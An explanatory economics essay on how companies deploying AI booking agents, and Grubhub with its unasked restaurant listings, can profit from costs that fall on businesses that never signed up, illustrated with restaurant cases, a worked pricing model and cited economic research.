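# How companies that deploy AI agents can profit from costs that fall on non-customers

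## What it means for an agent's costs to fall on non-customers

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person with little supervision, such as phoning businesses, sending messages, filling in web forms and making purchases. Most of these tasks involve somebody who never asked for the service, such as the restaurant that takes the call or the shop that receives the order, and who bears some of the cost in staff time, mistakes or lost business. Economists call this an external cost, meaning one that falls on someone outside the transaction that caused it, like the harm factory smoke does to neighbours. Unlike the factory's neighbours, the people affected by some AI services can stop the nuisance by signing up with the company behind it, which may give the company a reason to leave the nuisance in place. The main cases are the food-delivery company Grubhub, which listed restaurants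 without asking them, Amazon, which listed the goods of independent shops through an AI buying agent, and the agents from Google, Meta and others that phone and book on a customer's behalf.

### One phone call

Dave Strauss, who co-owns the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers its phone every day from 11am to take reservations. In late 2026, one caller sounded human but slightly off, and Strauss asked whether it was a bot. It replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process." Strauss argued with it and told it never to call again, but got little satisfaction because it did not argue back (Faisal, *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, 2026). Meta had just launched a personal agent named Muse in Britain, and press reports linked the two events. Nobody has confirmed that the caller was Muse (Kowalski, *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch*, 2026).

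The roles are the same whoever was behind the call. The deployer is the company that runs the agent and offers it to customers. The customer is the diner who wanted a table. The agent is the software on the call, though the term also covers a human worker directed by a program. Strauss's restaurant is a non-customer, meaning a person or business that the agent deals with but that has no agreement with the deployer (assuming, as his reaction suggests, that he had signed nothing). Outreach is any contact that the agent starts with a non-customer: a call, a message, an order, a booking or a public listing. Muse can send emails, book travel, sell a car and lower a bill, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, and nearly all of these tasks involve contacting someone outside the arrangement between Meta and its user.

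How much of such a call counts as an external cost depends on what would have happened without the agent. If the diner had phoned personally, Strauss would have spent the same few minutes on the call. Only time beyond that is attributable to the agent, and there is good reason to expect some. A person who rings ten restaurants to compare tables gives up an evening, which keeps the number of calls down. An agent removes that effort for the customer, but the restaurant still spends as much time on each call. Kowalski reported that Meta's help page allows up to 20 Muse calls a day. If that limit applies to each user, as limits in subscription plans normally do, it does little to reduce calls to a popular restaurant that hundreds of users want to reach.

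A restaurant can bear an external cost and still gain overall. Google's search engine and maps also place automated calls for people looking for a table or a price, and Google tells businesses that the information they share can encourage customers to visit. A call that fills an empty table on a slow night is worth the interruption. Determining whether the bookings outweigh the interruptions requires sales data rather than anecdotes.

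### Joining, staying out and objecting

A person's or firm's outside option is how well off it is if it does not join a service. With most new services, those who don't join are about as well off as before. Agents change this because a business that turns down a deal does not keep the agent out. Meta has deals with Marks & Spencer, Currys, Sainsbury's and easyJet that let Muse use their websites and apps through connectors, which are direct technical links that a business provides so an agent can book or buy. Faisal reported that where a company offers no connector, the agent goes to its website instead. The website route may cause the business more trouble than a connector would.

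Deployers also want businesses to join because of the network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people or businesses take part. Muse is more useful to diners when it can book more restaurants. As more diners rely on Muse, a restaurant that is hard for it to reach loses more business. Each business that joins is therefore worth more to the deployer than any fee it pays.

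Much also depends on what happens when a business does nothing. An opt-in agent leaves a business alone until it agrees, while an opt-out agent goes ahead until the business objects. Google chose opt-out early on. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Auto Opting Businesses Into Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (2019) reports that in February 2019 local search specialists noticed that a setting allowing calls from Google's automated assistant was on by default for old and new businesses alike, and some were annoyed that they had to switch it off. Google had already been criticised for a lack of candour because, when it first demonstrated the assistant, the assistant did not identify itself to the restaurant and salon staff who answered, and it recorded the conversations. Google later promised that the assistant would identify itself at the start of a call, Newcomb (2019) wrote in *Fortune*.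 Identification matters to the choice between opt-in and opt-out because a business cannot object to a deployer without knowing who it is.

Agents do not have to work this way. Google brought agent booking to its British search service in April 2026 (Clemence, *Booking restaurants in the UK just got easier with AI in Search*, 2026). The diner finishes the booking on a platform the restaurant has already joined, such as OpenTable, without a phone call to the restaurant.

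### What outreach can cost

The most obvious cost is staff time, and not only time spent on calls. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, relayed complaints that New York restaurateurs had made to the food site Grub Street. One executive described emails that "all sound the same", with seven paragraphs about a wait for a table and a demand for compensation. These emails are a borderline case, because a diner who has a chatbot draft a complaint still sends it, so no agent has started the contact. As with the calls, though, the sender now needs very little effort, while the restaurant's staff need as much time as before to deal with each message.

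Agents' booking errors, and the refunds that follow, are another cost to restaurants. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of Golden Steer in New York, told Grub Street that "AI bookings have the highest likelihood of cancellation" and are the most prone to mistakes, such as a table for five when the party is two. When restaurants charge a cancellation fee, some diners reply with several pages written like a lawyer's letter. Signorelli is one owner and gave no rates, so her remark shows that the problem exists but gives little indication of its size. The mechanism is believable, though. A restaurant plans its staff around its bookings, and Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) notes that operators now have to check whether an agent has passed on the booking conditions correctly and can handle changes and cancellations. A diner who never saw the terms because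 software accepted them has a ready reason to object to the fee.

Some of this cost falls on other diners rather than the restaurant. Resy, an online booking platform, banned bots after agents that can refresh a page thousands of times took every free table at its restaurants. Barmann tried to book a table at a San Francisco restaurant the moment reservations opened, and a month of them were gone in about 90 seconds. Barmann suspected software but could not show it. The agent never deals with the human diners who lose out, so they are not non-customers in the sense above, but they are still worse off.

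A business can also lose control over its prices and its reputation. It loses control over prices mainly when a platform lists its goods itself, as Grubhub did. Its reputation is at risk whenever a deployer decides how the business appears to the public. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Hijacks Restaurants Booking System Leading To No Available Reservations* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a restaurant found that Google had replaced the booking link on its listing with the automated calling feature. The calls reached a recorded message telling people to book online, so Google's system gave up, and would-be diners saw no tables even though the restaurant was open and taking bookings. Google also phones and messages businesses to check their details, and it may post updates on their behalf based on what staff say. It emails the business each time, and the business can then review or remove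 the post.

It is harder to put a price on a restaurant's loss of contact with its own customers. Kimberley Coke, a concierge whom celebrities pay to secure tables, said that bookings through apps leave restaurants with no idea who is coming and with the risk that nobody will. Coke has an interest in the older way of booking, having made a living from phone calls and WhatsApp messages, but restaurateurs without that interest say something similar. Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand and two other London restaurants, objected to increasingly impersonal dealings and said he was going "more analogue", so that diners who phone will find it easier to get a good table. This is also a cost to King, who is giving up some of the convenience of online booking to keep a relationship with diners that an intermediary would otherwise take over.

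Finally, businesses that don't want the calls have to object, because Google includes them unless they opt out. Google makes the first step easy, since a business can say "Please stop calling my business" during a call. But the settings page has separate switches for customers' bookings and inquiries, for calls that keep the profile up to date, and for posts on the business's behalf. To stop calls that map its phone menu, a business must call another number and leave a voicemail. Even after opting out, it may get occasional manual calls to confirm its details.

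Objecting can also make matters worse. Tomina, who reported the case of the missing booking link, turned off the calling feature in the hope of getting the link back. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the listing then read "This merchant is not accepting reservations through Google at this time". The restaurant reportedly received more than 1,500 phone calls a month, so it could not realistically take those reservations by phone instead.

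Regulators offer non-customers only partial help. Before Muse launched in Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, talked to Meta and got the product's terms and conditions changed. Fairer terms do little for a restaurant that never accepted them. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, looks beyond customers and has stressed Meta's duties over the personal data of people who do not use Muse. Business Quarter found no comprehensive industry figures for these costs in Britain. The evidence on booking agents so far comes mostly from restaurant owners talking to reporters, and the owners reporters seek out tend to run restaurants where tables are scarce.

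### Side effect, tolerated cost, pressure to join

A deployer's relation to these costs can take three forms, which look much alike from the restaurant's end of the line.

The cost may be a side effect that the deployer has not noticed. This seems to be true of Google's repeated calls to a recorded message. They helped nobody, not even the diner who had asked Google for a table, and companies seldom set out to fail their own users.

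A deployer may also know about the cost and tolerate it because stopping would cost money. On its help page, Google promises to keep disruption low, limit repeat calls for the same information and avoid calling late at night or early in the morning, which is evidence that it knows its calls are a burden. It could call only businesses that had agreed, but it would then have to persuade them one by one and would reach fewer of them. Google need not gain from the annoyance itself, and would be just as well off or better if its calls annoyed no one.

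Pressure to join differs from mere tolerance because the cost itself helps the deployer recruit customers. The cost shrinks or ends when non-customers sign up, which gives them a reason to do so. Suppose someone offered the deployer a free and perfect way to spare non-customers the cost. A deployer that merely tolerates the cost would accept, but one that recruits through it would lose sign-ups by accepting and so would have a reason to refuse.

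Even then, a company can profit from the burden on outsiders without having planned it. Sign-ups may rise because outsiders want relief, while nobody at the company has asked why. The company may also keep the burden going without quite deciding to, because every proposal to fix the problem appears to hurt growth.

Internal documents are the best evidence of what a company knew and wanted. If a dated complaint reached a manager, the burden on non-customers was no longer an unnoticed side effect after that date. A sales plan that treats annoyed non-customers as leads comes close to proving that the company intended the burden. Such documents usually surface only through lawsuits or official inquiries, and their absence shows little, since a company can benefit from a burden that no memo mentions.

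Outsiders can more easily observe how a deployer handles removal requests: how long removal takes, whether it lasts, whether it covers every kind of contact, and what a business loses by asking for it. A clumsy procedure does little to show that the deployer wants the burden, because a good procedure costs money and a deployer that merely tolerates the burden will also put off building one. Unequal treatment is stronger evidence. If businesses that sign up get prompt relief while those that refuse wait for weeks, or if the staff who receive removal requests pass them to the sales team, saving money no longer explains the pattern.

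The remaining test is whether anyone sells relief from the burden. If a contract ends the burden but a free request does not, the deployer benefits from the burden, whether or not it intended to. Google's calls are a weak example because both the calls and the opt-out are free. A firm does need a Google Business Profile to use the finer controls, which is the closest Google comes to charging.

Pressure to join also requires that the company whose agents cause the nuisance gain when relief is sold, either directly or through a partner that shares the revenue. Strauss says his restaurant now gets a lot of emails offering to hand its bookings and phone calls over to AI. A seller with no connection to the calling agents may profit from the nuisance but cannot increase or reduce it, so it is an ordinary business selling a remedy. Nobody can yet check whether the call to Bouchon Racine meets this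 requirement, because nobody has established whose agent it was.

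## Why making non-customers worse off can raise profit

A restaurant that signs up with the company whose agents keep interrupting it gets both the service and an end to the interruptions. It will pay something for each, so the company can charge more than the service alone is worth.

### What a business will pay to join

Let *v* be the monthly value of the service to a business, before any fee and relative to a world without the deployer. It can be negative, since a restaurant may lose more through mistaken bookings and weaker contact with its diners than it gains in trade. Let *b* be the monthly burden on a business that stays out, and *f* the monthly fee. A business that joins ends the month with *v* − *f*, and one that stays out ends it with −*b*. Joining is at least as good as staying out when *v* − *f* ≥ −*b*, or equivalently when *v* + *b* ≥ *f*.

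The most a business will pay is therefore *v* + *b*. For most products *b* is zero, so a buyer who pays $30 has shown that the product is worth at least $30 to them. If the burden on non-customers is $40, a restaurant may pay $30 for a service worth −$5 to it, because it loses $35 by joining and $40 by staying out. Growth in the number of paying restaurants is then weak evidence that the service is good.

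Only the part of the burden that joining removes counts towards *b*. If joining cuts a restaurant's unwanted calls from ten a month to six, the restaurant will pay extra only for the four it avoids. A nuisance that members and outsiders suffer equally adds nothing to the fee.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 restaurants, with *v* spread evenly from −$100 to $100 a month, so there are five restaurants for each dollar in that range. Serving them costs the platform nothing, and it charges them all the same fee.

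With no burden, a restaurant joins if *v* is at least *f*. At a fee of *f*, 5 × (100 − *f*) restaurants join, and the platform collects *f* times that number. Revenue is zero at fees of $0 and $100 and peaks halfway between, at $50, when 250 restaurants join and pay $12,500 in total. They value the service at $75 on average, so they gain an average of $25 each, or $6,250 in total. The other 750 restaurants are unaffected.

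Now suppose every restaurant that stays out loses $40 a month. Each restaurant is then willing to pay $40 more to join than before, so 5 × (140 − *f*) restaurants join, and the best fee rises to $70. At that fee 350 restaurants join and revenue is $24,500. The most reluctant of them values the service at $30 and pays $70, so it loses $40, the same as if it had stayed out.

| Per month | No burden | $40 burden |
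|---|---|---|
| Best fee | $50 | $70 |
| Restaurants that join | 250 | 350 |
| Platform's revenue | $12,500 | $24,500 |
| Combined position of those that join | +$6,250 | −$1,750 |
| Combined position of those outside | $0 | −$26,000 |
| Combined position of all restaurants | +$6,250 | −$27,750 |

The platform gains $12,000 a month and the restaurants lose $34,000. Of the 350 restaurants that join, 200 value the service at less than the $70 they pay and would have been better off if the platform had never existed. In the platform's accounts, they would look the same as the 150 satisfied customers.

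Burdening people usually costs something too. At the $70 fee, 650 restaurants remain outside, and $12,000 divided by 650 is about $18. The burden pays as long as it costs the platform less than that per outside restaurant each month. (If the platform also lowers its fee to leave fewer restaurants outside, it can afford slightly over $19.)

Each extra dollar of burden is also worth more to the platform than the last, because it lets the platform collect roughly one more dollar from every member, and membership grows with the burden. The first dollar is worth about $250 a month to the platform, and at a burden of $40 the next dollar is worth about $350. A team that tries different fees and call volumes and keeps whichever brings in the most money will increase the burden without discussing it.

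### Outside options in economic theory

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) contains the general result. In its model, one party, the principal, offers contracts to many others, and each of them cares about what the rest sign. The principal can raise each price until the other side is barely better off accepting than refusing. Its profit therefore equals the total gain to all the parties minus the sum of what the others would get by refusing. This means the principal can earn more either by creating value or by making refusal worse for the others.

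Segal showed that if contracts neither harm nor benefit those who refuse them, the principal's choice is also the best one for the parties as a group. This is true even if the contracts harm people who accept, because the principal has to compensate them through the price. The principal doesn't have to compensate those who refuse, so harming them leads it to sign too many contracts. That result holds when the total gain depends only on the total amount traded and everyone trades in the same units. Without those conditions the principal can sign too few, as Segal showed with a two-party counterexample.

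The restaurant example shows the excess if the platform can charge each restaurant its maximum fee, as Segal's principal can. Without the burden, the platform would sign the 500 restaurants with a positive *v* and collect $25,000. With the $40 burden, it would sign 700 and collect $49,000, and the extra 200 would be paying for a service that has negative value to them.

Segal's model fits agent outreach only in part. In the model, a restaurant that refuses suffers because *other restaurants accept*. This happens when diners come to rely on an agent that reaches its competitors more easily, and the restaurant loses business. But the phone call to Bouchon Racine could have come even if no restaurant had signed anything. Segal's principal also has to make its offers in public. When each party sees only its own offer, the principal can no longer influence what the others expect from refusing,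 so it has no incentive to worsen their outside options. A deployer does not have this problem, because a restaurant can tell how often its phone rings without seeing anyone else's contract.

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) begins with an extreme case. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil. Neither the United States nor Russia wanted the missiles, but both feared that somebody else would get them, and both rewarded Ukraine for giving them up. American support in 1994 included $350 million in economic aid and $350 million towards dismantling.

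In one model, a seller owns a single object, and each buyer suffers a loss if a rival gets it. The seller announces that if a buyer declines to take part, the object will go to the rival who would hurt that buyer most. Buyers then pay to avoid that outcome, including buyers who will never own the object. If every possible owner would harm the others by more than the object is worth to that owner, the seller earns most by keeping the object and charging every buyer.

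In their example with two buyers, each buyer's value for the object and the harm each would do to the other by owning it are random amounts between 0 and 1. The seller's best scheme raises about 1.11 on average, compared with about 0.42 from the best auction of a harmless object with the same values. Every buyer pays at least 0.375, even one with no chance of winning.

All the buyers would do better if they refused together, because there would be no sale and no payments. But once the others have refused, any one buyer gains by buying the object for slightly less than it is worth to that buyer, so the boycott collapses unless the buyers can pay one another to keep refusing. Restaurants considering a joint refusal would face a similar temptation if the first to sign got the diners the others turned away.

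The seller in this model has a single object to sell and can bind itself to carry out a threat even when doing so would lose it money. Deployers rarely make such commitments, but a deployer whose agent already calls restaurants for paying customers does not need to. Deployers also have a means of pressure that the seller lacks. Jehiel and colleagues did not let the seller "dump" the object on a buyer who stayed away, whereas agent outreach consists largely of acting on businesses that have stayed away.

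### People who join because staying out is worse

Theory cannot establish that real people pay to escape a burden created by the thing they are buying. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, devised an experiment to measure this for TikTok and Instagram, using more than 1,000 students at American colleges. They asked the students to put a price on three situations, each lasting four weeks:

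- The student deactivates the account while everyone else carries on.
- The student deactivates while the researchers also pay all other participating students at the same university to do so.
- All participating students, the student included, deactivate together.

To remove the reason to exaggerate, the researchers would draw a monetary offer at random and put it into effect only if the student's earlier answers implied accepting it. They told students, truthfully, that the campus-wide deactivation would go ahead if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the university's students.

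*Product market traps in social media* (2026) updates the figures. Users wanted an average of $55 to quit TikTok alone and $47 to quit Instagram alone. When others would also be asked to leave, the price fell to $39 and $37, as expected for services that are more useful when friends are on them. But users would pay an average of $24 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $6 for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence.

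In terms of the joining condition, the price of quitting alone is *v* + *b*, since it compares using the platform with being the one left out. The price of everyone leaving is close to *v*, because it compares the platform with its absence. The difference, which corresponds to *b*, averages $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. A researcher who looked only at the $55 price of quitting TikTok alone would conclude that TikTok benefits its users considerably, but only because that price compares using TikTok with being left out instead of with its absence.

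To check whether students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies or phones, Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same questions about map apps, which people use without caring much who else does. Maps kept a large positive value, and only 5% of those asked would prefer a world without them. Among users who wished the social platforms didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

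The dollar amounts are less certain than the pattern. Students considered the campus-wide Instagram deactivation only about 45% likely, though those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the platform. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledged that college students may also fear exclusion more than older people do. Their conclusion that a firm can raise demand for a product by "making the experience of not using it worse" does not depend on the exact amounts. As examples of design that widens the gap between using a product and not using it, they noted that TikTok hides video comments from people without accounts and that X blocks them from seeing full threads.

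These students suffer from being left out, so a new social network has to become popular before staying off it hurts them. An agent's calls can burden restaurants from its first day, before any have joined, because the calls intrude on them. The students also pay no fee and feel the loss personally. A restaurant can weigh the cost of the calls against the subscription, which should make it less prone to join out of anxiety but no less willing to pay for relief.

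### Gaining from businesses that never join

A deployer can make money from non-customers even if none of them ever signs up, because access to them is part of what it sells. Diners will pay more for an agent that can try any restaurant than for one limited to restaurants that have a contract with the deployer. Grubhub similarly widened its selection by listing restaurants that had not agreed to be listed.

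Suppose each restaurant the platform offers brings in $5 a month from diners, whether or not the restaurant has joined. In the version with no burden, the 250 members bring in $1,250. If the platform offers all 1,000 restaurants without asking them, they bring in $5,000. The extra $3,750 comes entirely from the wider selection, so the platform would earn it even if its contacts caused the restaurants no trouble.

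Selection also helps fund the pressure on outside restaurants to join. A call that a diner requests serves the diner and burdens the restaurant, so the deployer may earn money from the same act that makes outside restaurants want to join. With the $5 included, the burden is worth imposing at a cost of up to about $24 per outside restaurant, rather than $18.

If the platform in the example adopted a free method that spared non-customers all the trouble, restaurants would stop paying for relief, and the platform's monthly income would fall from $29,500 to $17,500. The $5,000 from diners would not change.

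The incentive remains even if businesses pay nothing to join. In that case, 500 of the 1,000 restaurants join if there is no burden, and 700 join if the burden is $40. The extra 200 may be valuable to the deployer because they attract customers to it, or because a connector is cheaper to run than an agent that has to navigate a website. This version may fit AI agents better than one with a monthly fee, since a deployer can earn its money from the agent's users.

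New marketplaces have long had trouble attracting users because each side joins for the selection on the other. Diners, for example, have no reason to join until restaurants do, and vice versa. Economists call such a business a two-sided market. In *Chicken and Egg* (2002), Bernard Caillaud and Bruno Jullien described a solution they called divide and conquer, in which the company pays one side to join, even at a loss, and recovers the money from the other side once the first has arrived. Armstrong surveyed the early work in *Competition in two-sided markets (2002 version)*, and one of his main questions was which side, if either, gets the subsidy.

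The platform can avoid the subsidy by contacting restaurants that haven't agreed to join. To get all 1,000 to agree, it would have to pay each one $100 a month, or $100,000 a month in total, because the most reluctant would lose that much by joining. It could pay less if it knew which restaurants would accept less. If its agent calls all 1,000 instead, diners can reach the same restaurants, the platform pays only for the calls, and the restaurants bear the rest of the cost.

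The standard models of two-sided markets do not fit this case because they generally treat a business that has not joined a platform as absent from it and unaffected by it. Bursztyn and colleagues made the same criticism of research on network effects, which usually sets the value of not using a product at zero. The two-sided market models can explain why a platform would pay restaurants to join, but they cannot represent a platform that uses restaurants without their agreement.

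### What reduces the gain

Some businesses will refuse on principle. The platform's revenue falls by the share of restaurants that would otherwise have signed but now refuse out of anger. In the example, 49% of them would have to refuse before revenue dropped from $24,500 back to $12,500. Anger can do more damage than this where it spreads, or where restaurants have other ways to fill their tables. Jeremy King refused in this way by turning to telephone bookings, but King's restaurants are well known and most are not.

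An easy way to opt out matters more. No restaurant will pay $40 to end a burden that it can end with $5 of effort, so the easiest way out sets an upper limit on *b*. If asking for removal takes $5 of effort a month and works, the best fee falls to $52.50 and revenue to about $13,800, only $1,300 more than with no burden. Google lets a business stop its calls by asking during one. If that request worked every time, Google would, by this reasoning, have little to gain from annoying anyone. The limit rises again if opting out has a drawback, as it did for the restaurant that was listed on Google as not accepting reservations after it switched the calls off.

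Businesses can block agents, and the deployer does not control whether they do. Resy banned bots, and a restaurant can hang up on them. But a business that blocks every agent also turns away the real diners behind some of the calls, and it loses more of them as more diners use agents. A deployer with many customers is therefore harder to block than one with few, even if its calls are equally irritating.

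A bad reputation reduces profit mainly by driving away paying customers. Diners who arrive to find no table, or who see their favourite restaurant complaining in the press, may drop the service. If the platform had 10,000 diners worth $10 a month each, losing 1,200 of them would cancel the $12,000 gain. This protects restaurants only when diners notice the harm. They would notice a wrong booking, but would probably miss twenty calls that interrupt the restaurant's lunch service.

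Legal risk adds to the cost of each contact. A 1% chance each month of having to pay an outside restaurant $2,000 costs the platform $20 on average, which is more than the $18 it gains by burdening the restaurant. A much larger penalty that regulators almost never impose would deter the platform less. To claim the money, the restaurant also has to know whose agent called, which the staff of Bouchon Racine could not establish.

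Competition among deployers cuts each one's gain but does not necessarily help the restaurant. Suppose four deployers each cause $10 of the $40 burden. Joining one ends only that company's calls, so each can charge only as if *b* were $10. Its best fee is $55 and its revenue about $15,100. A restaurant that joins none still bears the full $40, and it would need four contracts to avoid it. A competitor that promised never to contact restaurants without permission could not reduce this burden either, because signing with it would not stop the others' calls.

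Research on competing platforms gives further reason for doubt. *Two-sided markets, competitive bottlenecks and exclusive contracts* analyses markets where sellers regard the platforms as interchangeable but buyers have favourites. The platforms compete for buyers by subsidising them, while sellers join several platforms and keep none of the gains from trade. If the sellers are restaurants, this competition passes the benefits to diners. Belleflamme and Peitz (2018) found that the pattern is not universal, because when one side can join several platforms, that side sometimes gains, and sometimes both sides do. Neither analysis includes a burden on outsiders. If competition leaves restaurants only as well off as they would be by staying out, a burden on outsiders also makes the restaurants that join worse off.

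### When each contact costs almost nothing

Suppose each unwanted call costs a restaurant $4 in staff time and disruption, so ten calls a month add up to the $40 burden. Suppose also that the restaurant could protect itself another way for $40, so further calls would not make it pay more.

If the platform employs people to make the calls at $2 each, ten calls to each of the 650 outside restaurants cost $13,000 a month. The burden brings in only $12,000, so the platform is better off leaving the restaurants alone. Making fewer calls does not help, because the first dollar of burden on each outside restaurant is worth imposing only if it costs the platform less than about 33 cents, and here it costs 50. If software makes the same calls for ten cents each, they cost $650 a month, and the platform comes out more than $11,000 ahead. The burden on the restaurants is the same either way, but with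 software the platform no longer has a financial reason to hold back.

The cost of human callers used to protect non-customers incidentally, by limiting how often companies called them. It also kept small businesses off call lists, since few companies would pay a person to call a café that brings in $5 a month. At ten cents a contact, the café is worth calling too, so cheap outreach reaches more businesses and reaches each one more often.

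When contacting a business costs almost nothing, the amount of outreach depends on how many businesses refuse, how easily they can opt out, what diners notice and what the law will punish. These limits then matter more, but they also come under more strain, because a procedure that copes with a few objections a week may fail when thousands of businesses object. Charging the sender for each contact would bring back some of the restraint that cost used to provide.

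Businesses can use cheap software too. If an automated answering service handled the calls for $15 a month, no restaurant would pay more than $15 to end them, and the most revenue the platform could earn would fall to about $16,500 before the cost of the calls. That is still more than it earns with no burden. Restaurants that bought the answering service would be $15 a month worse off than before the calls began, and the answering company's business would depend on the calls continuing.

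## How Grubhub listed restaurants without asking and pressed them to sign

Grubhub takes food orders online and delivers many of them. For most of its first 15 years it listed only restaurants that had signed a contract and paid a commission on each order. In late 2019 it began adding restaurants in bulk without asking them, and by early 2020 they outnumbered the restaurants under contract. The added restaurants were non-customers, and the agent was the driver whom Grubhub's software sent to their counters on a diner's behalf.

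The fullest account of the practice comes from a lawsuit that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, and the state of Illinois filed against Grubhub in December 2024. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) quotes internal messages, audits and a marketing plan. Its claims are allegations that no court has weighed, because the two sides announced a settlement on the day of the filing. The agencies chose which lines to quote, and Grubhub denied wrongdoing. Grubhub's statements to shareholders (Grubhub, 2019) are a useful check because the company published them voluntarily and before any lawsuit.

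### What happened to an order

When a diner orders from a partner restaurant, the diner pays Grubhub, which automatically sends the order to the restaurant and a driver. Grubhub had no such link with restaurants that hadn't signed an agreement, so drivers handled those orders by hand.

According to the FTC, Grubhub first built a listing using opening hours, addresses, menus, prices and delivery times from third-party sources, and nobody checked them manually. The listing typically appeared as an advertisement at the top of Google's results, above the restaurant's own entry. A diner who searched for a pizzeria by name, meaning to order from it directly, could end up on Grubhub instead, and a pizzeria with its own drivers lost the delivery. For a restaurant that did not deliver, the advertisement might have brought in a new customer, so the effect on sales has to be measured.

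After the diner had ordered and paid, Grubhub sent the order to a driver, who placed it with the restaurant by phone or through its website. Sometimes the driver found that the restaurant was closed, did not have the dish or charged a different price. The FTC alleged that in many such cases Grubhub cancelled the order without telling the diner why. The restaurant's staff had then spent time on a call that brought in no money, and the diner was annoyed with the restaurant.

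Restaurants lost money most directly when drivers could not pay. Drivers had to use a card that Grubhub supplied, but some cards had too little money on them or failed for other reasons, and some restaurants accepted only cash. Drivers could not pay with their own money because Grubhub would not refund them, and they got no live payment help, which Grubhub offered on partner orders. By the time the payment failed, the kitchen had cooked the food. The restaurant could throw it away or give it to the driver for free to avoid a complaint from a diner who had already paid Grubhub.

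The extra steps slowed delivery, and the delivery times Grubhub showed diners were often wrong. Grubhub did not tell diners which restaurants had not partnered with it, so when food arrived late or cold, diners blamed the restaurant. They complained to it, left bad reviews on Google and Yelp, and eventually stopped ordering. One restaurant told a Grubhub executive that drivers without the right containers were delivering its food lukewarm and soggy.

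Most of these costs arose because the restaurant had no contract. A restaurant that signed one would receive orders automatically and have a working method of payment and presumably a correct menu, so these costs belong in *b*, the burden that a restaurant escapes by joining. Lost direct orders don't belong in *b*, because a restaurant that signed would still receive some orders through Grubhub that it used to receive directly, and would now pay commission on them.

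Restaurants also had trouble finding out that Grubhub was responsible. The FTC alleged that Grubhub told drivers to order in the diner's name and pose as the diner at the counter. A former executive discussed having drivers leave their Grubhub thermal bags outside. Grubhub had a commercial reason to hide its role. Its audits found that restaurants often refused an order once they learned where it came from, either because they did not want to deal with Grubhub or because they suspected a scam. Refusing was a restaurant's easiest defence, but staff first had to recognise the driver as Grubhub's.

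### Many listings, few orders

Non-partnered listings peaked at more than 325,000, according to the FTC, and made up between 20% and 53% of all restaurants on Grubhub from 2019 to 2022. The company added 150,000 of them in the last quarter of 2019. It added 15,000 partners in the same quarter, the trade publication Restaurant Dive reported. Grubhub could create a non-partnered listing from data alone, without a salesperson having to persuade the restaurant.

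Grubhub received no commission on orders from non-partnered restaurants, and these orders cost more to fulfil, so diners paid higher fees. In early 2020 the fees averaged $10.99 on a non-partnered order, compared with $3.87 to $5.56 on a partner order. The table estimates what Grubhub collected on each kind of order, using the average order of about $33 that it reported for late 2019 and the commission rates in the complaint. The totals are approximate because the figures come from different years.

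| Per delivered order | Partner | Non-partnered |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the diner | $3.87–$5.56 | $10.99 |
| Restaurant's commission (15–20%) | $5.00–$6.60 | none |
| Restaurant's payment for delivery (about 10%) | $3.30 | none |
| Total to Grubhub | about $12–$15.50 | about $11 |

On these figures, Grubhub earned between $1 and $4.50 more per order once a restaurant signed. It could also expect more orders, because diners often gave up when they saw the higher fee for unsigned restaurants. So it had a reason to sign up the restaurants it had listed, whether or not it wanted to burden them.

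The non-partnered restaurants made up about half of all listings but brought in a low-single-digit percentage of orders. Grubhub handled about 502,600 orders a day in that quarter, according to Nation's Restaurant News. If 3% of them went to 150,000 non-partnered restaurants, each received an average of about one order every ten days. At 1%, it was one a month. The true rate was somewhat higher because Grubhub added many of these restaurants partway through the quarter. Still, the typical one would hardly have noticed, so the burden must have fallen mainly on the popular ones.

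Such small numbers also weaken the case that the listings drove growth. Orders rose by about 45,000 a day from the previous quarter, and non-partnered restaurants can account for at most about a third of that. Some of their orders would have gone to partners anyway. The FTC pointed out that partners lost business to neighbours on the same app that paid no commission. Internally, Grubhub credited the listings with "massive growth everywhere". A listing can still help to keep a diner who rarely orders from it. Adam DeWitt, Grubhub's president, told investors that a loyal diner whose local favourite had been missing from Grubhub could now order from it there, even at a slightly higher price.

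### How a removal request became a sales call

In October 2019, Grubhub told shareholders that it would invest "aggressively" in its sales staff to turn as many of these restaurants as possible into paying partners, as quickly as possible. Its methods became public later, in the complaint.

The FTC alleged that when a restaurant phoned to ask for removal, customer service staff had to transfer the call to the sales team, who warned that the restaurant could lose any business it had gained on the platform. A marketing plan's stated aim was to get restaurants "hooked on the incremental online business" and then negotiate a normal contract. To help make the sale, Grubhub might also raise a restaurant's ranking and visibility so that it got more orders. The advice in one internal message was to stay "as close to unnoticed as possible until the volume gets super material". A restaurant that gets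 one order every ten days has little to complain about but also little to lose by leaving, so the sales team had no leverage until orders increased.

Restaurants that wanted to leave often got no answer. One asked for more than three years and blocked Grubhub's payment cards to stop the orders. Thousands sent cease-and-desist letters threatening legal action, and many said they had already asked repeatedly. Grubhub responded faster to publicity. When a reporter from the food site Eater told Grubhub about a story accusing it of "impersonating a restaurant", Grubhub took the listing down within three hours and conceded internally that the owner had "a good argument to make". Before another story, in the *New York Post*, Grubhub contacted some of the restaurants so it could tell the paper it was responding.

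Legal risk made Grubhub more careful, but mainly with businesses that had lawyers. One employee advised against adding the steakhouse chain Texas Roadhouse, which had already sent a cease-and-desist letter, and asked whether Dairy Queen and two other chains had "cooled off" long enough to go back on the platform. An independent pizzeria had to go to a reporter instead.

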